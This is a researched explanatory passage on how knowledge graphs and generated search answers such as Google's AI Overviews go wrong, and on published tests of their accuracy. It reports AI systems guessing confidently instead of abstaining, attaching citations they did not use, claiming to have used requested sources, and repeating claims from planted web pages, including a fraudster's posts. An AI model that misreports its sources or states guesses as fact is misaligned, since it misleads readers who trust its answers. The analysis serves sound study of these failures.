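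A random sample of stored triples would be a poor substitute. Most searches concern a small number of well-known entities, so an error in a film star's entry reaches far more readers than one in a village's entry. In the NELL and YAGO2 sets, Gao and colleagues found that entities with more triples tended to have more accurate ones. If this holds for Google's graph, the facts that readers see are probably more accurate than the average stored fact. However, vandals also prefer to target famous people. A sample of stored triples would also miss errors that arise after storage, such as a stranger's photograph in a panel.

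### Coverage of little-known entities

Missing facts don't lower a graph's accuracy, so its makers could raise it by deleting everything doubtful. Andrade and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how many acceptable facts this can remove. When they kept only the triples that the type check positively validated, human labellers found 98% of them acceptable, but the filter had removed 517 of the 1,008 acceptable triples. Correcting the schema's definitions of some common properties raised the share of acceptable triples kept from 49% to 73%, with almost no loss of quality.

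Knowledge graphs have many more gaps for some properties than for others. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) compared 76 facts that a language model had written with Wikidata. Of the 21 birth and death years, 20 matched, but none of the nine statements about who had influenced whom did, because Wikidata records few such relationships. Of all 76 facts, 13 were missing from Wikidata and another 26 seemed to contradict it, but for 24 of those 26 the software had looked up the wrong entity. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how easily an automatic comparison can make a true statement look false when the graph is incomplete or the names are ambiguous.

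Little-known entities have the largest gaps. In Andrade and colleagues' collection, the 1,000 essential topics had 120 triples each on average, and the 1,000 random articles had fewer than six. The difference in facts about the entities themselves is probably smaller, because the collection also includes triples in which the entity is the value. Everyone recorded as born in Cairo, for example, adds to Cairo's total, up to a limit of 50 triples per property. The essential topics were the subject of only about eight triples each.

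The random articles don't cover the most obscure entities either, since each entity has a Wikipedia page. Many people and most small businesses have no page, so DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia, has little information on them. Coverage is uneven even among subjects with a page. The 325 biographies in the random group had about seven triples each, but the 89 science topics had only 53 triples in total, so at least 36 of those topics had none.

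## How a generated answer is made and where errors enter

When a knowledge graph has no date of birth for someone, a lookup returns nothing, but a language model that lacks the date will usually produce one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

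Search engines usually give the model web pages to write from, which helps with questions like this one. But what the model learned in training can end up in the answer too.

### Answering from memory

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge body of text so that it assigns high probability to the kind of text people write. In post-training, they adjust it to be a helpful assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They call any plausible falsehood a hallucination, whether or not the training text supports it. This distinction hardly matters when the training text is error-free, because then it supports no falsehoods.

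Their proof compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a test-taker: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items it gets wrong is its misclassification rate, and

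error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid with how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could fit the text better simply by scaling it.

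Suppose a model has learned nothing about one person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

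A model that reliably wrote only true statements would have to give them more probability than false ones, and those probabilities could be used to tell the two apart. Where the training text provides no way to distinguish true statements from false ones, a calibrated model must make errors.

### Facts that appear once

A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

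The full result subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the floor is about 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data.

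The facts a model has seen set the error rate because they can be used to estimate how many it has *not* seen. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further mentions would be of people who have not come up yet, because two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once. A model that had memorised all four birthdays would still have to guess the new ones. The theorem therefore does not depend on models forgetting what they have seen once, though Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that the text repeats often.

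Once a knowledge graph stores a fact, a lookup returns it every time, whether it came from a single obituary or a thousand pages. Repetition can affect whether the fact is stored in the first place, as it did in Google's Knowledge Vault. If the fact is missing, the lookup returns nothing, whereas a calibrated language model that lacks the fact spreads its probability over the possible answers and produces one of them.

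### Why the floor does not apply to every model

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real text, which contains mistakes and many wordings of the same fact.

This kind of theory also handles truth awkwardly. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or "I don't know" replies, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that this framework counts any statement that can occur in the source of the training text as a fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, repeating a hoax from Wikipedia would not count as a hallucination, but making a true statement missing from Wikipedia would.

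The assumption that matters most for search is calibration. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Both are consistent with the theorem because they fit the training text badly, which makes δ large and leaves the floor on errors at or near zero. A calibrated model can also reply "I don't know", but only about as often as the training text does. If post-training teaches a model to abstain more often, the floor no longer limits how low its error rate can go. A knowledge graph that shows nothing when it lacks a triple is close to the database program.

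Search is another way to avoid the error floor, because the singleton result assumes that a model's only information about a birthday comes from its training examples. A model that retrieves the person's obituary can also use the information in it.

Models could therefore avoid many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward them for guessing. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers compete on, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the average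 score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

The same incentive affects models with search, since a guess still scores better than no answer when the search finds nothing useful. Search also does little for errors that don't come from missing facts. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and found the one D.

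### From the query to a set of pages

To generate an answer from the web, a search engine rewrites the query, retrieves pages, chooses passages from them, has a language model write the answer, and attaches citations. *Generative summaries for search results*, a 2023 patent, gives the most detailed public account of Google's process. A patent covers methods a company might use, so it doesn't prove current practice. Google's guides for website owners do match the patent's outline, however.

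Outsiders see only the query, the answer and the links. Oumi, a startup that tested AI Overviews for The New York Times, acknowledges that it could not know exactly what text Google had given the model. It can therefore be hard to trace an error in the answer to a particular step.

Rewriting turns one query into several, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The patent describes a simpler rewrite, in which a photograph of an avocado and the spoken question "is this healthy" become "is an avocado healthy". If the system misunderstands the question at this step, it may produce a good answer to a different question.

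A well-known error came soon after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, when people asked "How many rocks should I eat?" The system treated the question as sincere and recommended rocks for their minerals. In *AI Overviews: About last week*, Google explained that practically nobody had searched for this before and that hardly any web page took the question seriously. One of the few that addressed it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google blamed its handling of both nonsensical queries and satire, so the error began with the query and retrieval made it worse.

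Retrieval uses the engine's ordinary ranking. According to the patent, the system may take the top few results, weighing how well a page matches the query, how popular and recent it is, and how trustworthy its author or site seems. The user's location and search history can also count. These signals help find good pages, but they can also select a popular, relevant page that was written as a joke.

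Fortune (2024) reported that a Google AI overview advised people whose cheese was sliding off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Google traced advice of this kind to sarcastic or "troll-y" posts in discussion forums. Because the model took the advice from a source rather than inventing it, checking whether the source supported the answer would probably not have revealed the error. Google responded by limiting satirical content and the use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could mislead.

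### Choosing passages

Web pages are often long, so the system may give the model only extracts, which can leave out the line that answers the question. The patent describes choosing snippets that share words with the query or have a similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). If the material is still too long, another language model can summarise it first, which can introduce more errors. Google Cloud sells businesses a search product whose documentation, *Get search summaries (Legacy)*, describes a setting that generates summaries from the most relevant "chunks" of documents.

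This may explain an error that The New York Times reported in April 2026, in an article that The Star republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The query was for the year that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among 165 inductees. If the extract did not include his name, the model drew a false conclusion from incomplete text. If the model received the whole list, it overlooked his name. In either case, an accurate overview would have stated only that the model could not find a record.

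Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, got a similar answer when he asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. The search had evidently found a relevant page, but it is unclear from the published account whether the model received any of the page's text. The model might also have relied on training text from before Hogan died.

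### Writing the answer

The model receives the question and the passages, then continues the text one word at a time, just as it does without search. The passages make the model more likely to use their contents, but it can still draw on what it learned in training. The patent explicitly allows for this, describing summaries that include relevant "world knowledge" from the model that nobody could derive from the retrieved pages. Google's 2024 post describes AI Overviews as built to show only information that top web results back up. Both descriptions can be true if a later check removes whatever the pages don't support, but that check would have to work very well.

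Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misread it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* recounts another of the Times cases, a question about which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google's search found a tourism site with the correct answer, the Little River, but the overview named the Neuse River. The Neuse also flows past Goldsboro, so the answer looks reasonable, and a reader could easily overlook the word "west". A knowledge graph would be unlikely to make this mistake, mostly because it probably wouldn't have a property for the river to the west of a city.

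The sources may also disagree. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's overview gave 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of his death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. The overview had three links:

- a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit, without an opening date
- a travel blog with inexact information about the opening
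- a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987

Google's researchers built Knowledge Vault with a separate program that compared conflicting values and gave each a probability. A model writing a paragraph may have no such step. It can give a year only because that year is the most likely next word, leaving no record of the alternative. Generated text has room to explain that sources give two dates, unlike a single field in a knowledge panel, but the overview in this case didn't do so.

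### Attaching citations

A system can add citations to a generated answer after writing the text, although people tend to assume that a writer consulted the cited sources first. The patent describes a system that takes a finished sentence, finds a candidate page and adds a link if their embeddings are close enough. The candidate can be one of the pages the model wrote from, or it can come from a new search for the sentence. Similarly, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models in its current products identify more supporting pages while they are generating a response.

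Closeness in meaning is a weak test of whether a page supports a sentence. "The museum opened in 1986" and "The museum opened in 1987" mean nearly the same thing, so a sentence with the wrong year could be linked to a page that gives the right one.

A model that writes its own citations can answer from memory and then cite whichever passage looks suitable. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model actually used that page. A citation added afterwards may well be correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

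Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran this kind of experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model five passages and a question. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

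Over three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13%. In a fourth set, based on other web text, it moved in only 3% of cases. The researchers had the model always choose the most probable next word, so the same input gave the same output and any change in citation came from the added words. Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but it is the share of citations that four misplaced words could redirect. The share that were unfaithful to begin with could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, with rewards for correct final answers, and found no clear improvement in how they cited.

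### Planted pages

People who know that an engine writes answers from web pages can publish pages for it to use. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, tested this with a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The post ranked him first at a South Dakota championship that did not exist. A day later, Google listed him first among journalists known for competitive eating and cited the fictitious win.

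Google told the Times that its ranking and safety systems block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't actually do. That fairly describes searches about hot-dog-eating journalists, but not a case the FBI described in 2026. Federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love, of Oregon, and an alleged accomplice with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Love allegedly met most of them on dating apps and told some that he played American football for the San Francisco 49ers. The National Football League and the team told investigators that he had never worked for either (Hong, 2026, *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash*).

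Some of the women became suspicious of Love and looked him up. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his social media posts. Love also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team. Looking up a new partner is an ordinary search, and here a generated answer looked like independent confirmation of his lie.

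The weakness is much the same as in the false report of Sam Altman's death. A team's website lists its players, but nobody publishes a list of people who are not players, so little contradicted Love's posts. Counting the pages that repeated the claim would not have helped, because he was the source for all of them. Google researchers had worked on detecting copied claims for knowledge graphs a decade earlier. A search engine could use the same idea to check whether anyone other than Love had reported that he played.

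### Two people in one answer

An answer can also combine true facts into a false statement. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that are each shared by more than one person on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages and asked language models to write a biography from them. Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. The passages came with their page titles, and some titles specified which Hanley the page was about, so the model had the information to tell the two people apart.

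The usual way to check a long answer misses this kind of error because it looks up each claim separately and reports the share that are true. Both claims about Hanley are on Wikipedia, so the biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's stricter method requires all the claims a reader would take to be about one person to match the same person's page. With this method, the score for a biography of John Hemming that combined three men fell from 100% to 71%. When human annotators scored the biographies, the method lowered the results for two open models by 8% to 16%. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, kept different people's details separate much better. These models are old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but the problem has not gone away. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, discusses it alongside rulings in which two German courts treated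 AI answers as the platform's own speech.

A knowledge graph can also merge two people into one entry, but once someone notices the error, the graph's maintainers can split the entry, and every later lookup will use the correction. A language model working from retrieved passages has to work out which person each passage describes every time it writes, so a correct answer about Hanley today does not guarantee a correct one tomorrow.

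### Live data in generated text

Some facts change too quickly for training text or ordinary web pages to stay current. For these, an engine can query a structured feed, which works more like a knowledge graph. Google says its generated answers can include product listings and local business details, which shops and businesses can supply through data feeds and profiles. Its guides also say fan-out searches cover different "data sources" as well as different subtopics.

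Google does not explain there how weather data reaches an answer, but the general method is simple. Suppose someone asks whether they need an umbrella in Louisville. The system recognises that the question is about weather, works out the place and sends a request to the feed. The feed returns a record with labelled fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Place | Louisville, Kentucky |
| Time | 15:00 |
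| Temperature | 31 °C |
| Chance of rain | 80% |

The system turns the record into text and adds it to the model's input, along with any web passages. The model can then write that rain is likely this afternoon and an umbrella would be a good idea.

The answer can be wrong even if the feed is accurate. The forecast might be for Louisville, Kentucky, when the user is in Louisville, Colorado. The model might copy a number incorrectly, or mix the live temperature with a monthly average from a travel page. If the sentence leaves out the time of the forecast, someone who reads it that evening cannot tell that it is out of date. An engine can prevent copying errors by displaying the feed's numbers directly in a separate box and having the model write only the advice around them.

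### Different answers to the same query

Google's system may generate a new answer each time someone searches. The Times reported that two identical queries, even seconds apart, can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one.

Some of the variation arises because systems often choose each next word at random, in proportion to its probability. This is how a model can give three birthdays for the same man. Always choosing the most probable word, as Khan and Bhuyan did, removes this source of variation, but a model whose most probable date is wrong will then give that wrong date every time.

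The retrieved pages can also vary. In the patent's example, a search for "history of Louisville" should return different pages for users in Kentucky and Colorado. The patent also describes rewriting a summary after the user opens a result, on the assumption that they now know what that page contains. New pages appear on the web all the time, and any change in the input can change the generated text.

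Individual errors are hard to confirm because the system may answer the same search differently each time. In May 2024, people shared fake screenshots of AI Overviews alongside real ones, and Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. If the same error appears, the screenshot is probably genuine, but if a correct answer appears, the screenshot may be fake or the answer may have changed.

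## How often generated search answers are wrong

Generated answers vary from one search to the next, so an error rate applies to a particular set of questions on particular dates. Published failure rates range from under 10% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

### The test for The New York Times

A widely quoted figure is that AI Overviews are right about nine times out of ten. It comes from Oumi, which tested them at the newspaper's request with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newspaper reported that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3.

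Oumi's program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a second program converted to text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the text with SimpleQA's reference answer. A separate model checked the cited pages, and more than half of the correct February answers contained something those pages did not support.

The 91% figure is based on 1,609 overviews in February, of which 137 were wrong. That is far fewer than 4,326 because some searches produced no overview, and Oumi dropped any overview whose cited passages it could not find. Sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points. The excluded questions are a bigger concern, because questions may well be easier when software can find the passages that answer them. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no overview appeared at first. Google says it shows overviews only when it has high confidence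 in them, so the retries may have collected some answers that most users would not have seen.

The improvement between the two rounds is also less certain than it looks, because only 158 questions had a usable overview both times. On those questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, or from about 17 wrong answers to nine or ten, a difference small enough that some of it could be luck.

An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong. In one case from the test, Google gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. The overview would have passed if the question had been about his age. The February overviews made about three claims each, so the share containing a false statement could be higher than 9%.

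Many of the cited pages were on social media, with Facebook the second most common source and Reddit the fourth. Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were right and 7% when they were wrong, so a Facebook link is a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google complained that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. Some readers of the article also asked how one AI system could reliably grade another.

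OpenAI designed SimpleQA's questions to be hard (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). People wrote questions with a single short answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person had to reach the same answer independently, and the sources had to include at least two different websites.

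This filter picks out questions that are hard to answer from memory. GPT-4o got 38% of them right without search. AI Overviews did far better because they could look things up. Google told the Times the same, and said that 28% of Gemini 3's answers were wrong when Google tested it without search.

SimpleQA leaves out much of what makes ordinary queries difficult for a system with search. Every question has an answer that doesn't change over time and can be found on at least two websites. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of them. No question asks whether a symptom is serious or who is winning today's election. Google is therefore right that the questions are unrepresentative, but that doesn't show that overviews do better on real searches. The company could find out by having people grade the overviews for a random sample of real queries, but it does not appear to have published results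 from such a test.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another benchmark, started with questions that many users had shown an interest in, then kept only those that were difficult for models. Its results therefore don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, even though the questions reflect real users' interests.

The complaint about incorrect reference answers is stronger. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, looked into every disagreement, and found 28 cases where the question or its reference answer was at fault. One question, for example, had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, and the overviews were right but marked wrong on all of them, the true accuracy in February would have been about 94%.

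Google researchers found more faults in the set when they cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. They also balanced the topics and the types of answer. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

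That 12% probably overstates the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA as a whole. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions in the earlier steps, they favoured ones that leading models had got wrong. Even a perfect model would be marked wrong on a question with a wrong reference answer, so faulty questions were more likely to be kept.

The researchers also gave numerical answers some leeway. Under the original grading instructions, one model's answer that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked incorrect because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Removing the doubtful questions and accepting near misses raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search, from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave future models room to improve. The model's score fell to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on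 the original set.

This undermines Oumi's reply to Google that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. The scores are similar because correcting the questions made the test easier, while selecting the hardest ones made it harder again. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence of how many of the 137 answers Oumi marked wrong were really wrong.

Haas and colleagues also report that models answer nearly every question in the cleaned set correctly once they can use tools such as search, though they give no percentage. The gap between that and 91% may be due partly to faulty questions and partly to the model, since Google was probably running Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3, in its search engine at the time, according to The Decoder. It also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, already available when the Times published its article, had a hallucination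 rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. That index tests models rather than Google Search, and nobody appears to have repeated Oumi's test on a newer version of AI Overviews.

Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that a ChatGPT model had graded and disagreed with only two of the grades. In their check of 1,000 questions, though, the same kind of grader marked 15 correct answers as wrong. An error of 1.5 percentage points hardly matters for a model that gets 60% of the questions wrong, but it does for one that gets 9% wrong. Oumi used a newer grader and checked a small sample by hand, but the only result it reports from that check is for the model that judged whether the cited pages supported the claims.

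Answers that deny a record exists are particularly hard to grade. One example is the overview that stated there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. SimpleQA has a third grade, "not attempted", for replies that neither give the reference answer nor contradict it, but Haas and colleagues found that a model gave different grades when it graded the same reply of this kind several times. Oumi's published results have only two categories, correct and incorrect, so some of the answers counted as incorrect may have been failures to answer.

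Correcting for most of these objections would raise the February figure, probably by a few points. Even then, it would not be an error rate for Google searches in general, although people soon used it as one.

### Errors per hour

The Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and a year has 8,760 hours. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, the calculation would be

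5,000,000,000,000 × 0.09 / 8,760 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

Many Google searches produce no AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches produce one, which gives 616 million wrong answers a day. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 queries that were trending in March and April 2026.

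| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per hour, at 9% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 50% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million |

Even the lowest row is an estimate, because it relies on trending queries. These are searches that many people suddenly start typing, often because of something in the news, and they may trigger overviews more or less often than routine searches do. In the same study, overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, so the total depends heavily on how many of the five trillion searches are questions.

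The 9% is no more reliable, because it comes from questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The last row would fall to about 800,000 an hour if overviews were wrong on only 1% of everyday queries, and it would rise if they did worse on everyday queries than on SimpleQA. The rate also may not apply to overviews that offer advice or list products, because it was measured on questions with one right answer. It seems safe to conclude that the number of wrong answers is large, since even 800,000 an hour is about seven billion a year, but the evidence does not support a particular figure.

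The Decoder points out that the study also does not compare the results with what people would have believed after an ordinary search. Websites contain errors too, and a person who reads three of them may still get the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how well AI assistants handle news stories, which change, unlike the answers in SimpleQA. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions, chosen from ones that audiences had asked, in 14 languages. Journalists at the broadcasters graded the answers.

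The journalists marked each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source did not have). They found a significant issue on at least one of these criteria in 45% of the answers, so that figure is not a factual error rate. They found significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, in 20%.

The gap between Gemini and the other assistants came mainly from sourcing:

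| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

On accuracy alone, all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%. The broadcasters had added an instruction to each question, such as "Use DW sources where possible". This may have increased the sourcing problems, since an assistant that found nothing suitable from the German broadcaster DW could still claim to have used it. The graders had an interest in the result, because they worked for the organisations whose work the assistants were summarising, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how their journalism is used. However, they also knew the stories better than most graders would.

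Difficulty varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Death tolls rise for weeks after an earthquake, and an assistant may combine reports from different days. Outdated answers were common. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope in at least one reply, although he had died in April. Copilot included the date of his death in the same reply. In another reply, Copilot told a reader worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

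The assistants almost never abstained. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

In the BBC's own results, journalists found significant issues of any kind in 51% of answers from December 2024 and 37% of answers from the 2025 round. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance could explain the six-point fall in accuracy problems but is unlikely to explain the 14-point fall in significant issues. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, so the two samples differ in more than date. The EBU does not appear to have published a later round, and the models it names, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

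A study of election questions shows even more clearly how much the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

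In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools passages copied from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported that the tools were wrong on more than 60% of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles in 200 attempts, expressed doubt in 15 replies and never declined to answer.

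The Tow Center measured how well the tools could find an article, and a tool might fail at that but still answer questions about the news well. The figures don't show how likely a search answer is to be false today, but they are a useful record of how rarely the tools of early 2025 expressed uncertainty.

### False claims and conspiracy theories

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, deliberately asks chatbots about false claims on topics in the news to see whether they repeat them. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the ten leading tools repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the web.

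The tools repeated falsehoods more often than in 2024, but they may also have given more good answers. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood in 18% of all cases, or about 26% of the answers they gave. That share of answers then rose to 35%. If the rest of the answers rejected the false claim, the share of questions that got a good answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. The change probably helped readers who would have believed the rumour anyway, but those who would have gone on to find the truth elsewhere were better off in 2024, when the tools left some questions unanswered.

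In August 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and the same company put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and got better results. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did less well than the chatbots, but Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they rejected the false claims more often than not. The claims differed from those in the 2025 test, so the two results can't show how much the tools improved.

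Other 2026 tests were less reassuring. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, it repeated a false claim that more than a third of the population had signed, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Copilot repeated the claim from AmigoNews.net, one of 13 linked fake news sites. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fabricated content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, sometimes even after the charity had published a correction they could have found.

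An Australian study of AI Overviews found that the wording of a query can also affect the answer. The researchers, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, describe the study in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, published by Ramsay (2026). For a week in January 2026, they collected Google's results for queries about "chemtrails" and 15-minute cities. People who believe in chemtrails think the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and confine residents. Some queries were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", while others used a believer's terms, such as "15 minute city segregation".

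Overviews generally rejected both theories, though often with little more than a statement that they were misinformation. But 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", Google's overview said that "the control aspect is where critics focus their backlash". This describes people who believe in a plot as critics of a policy. A fact-checker going through the overview claim by claim could easily miss the problem, because no part of the sentence is clearly false.

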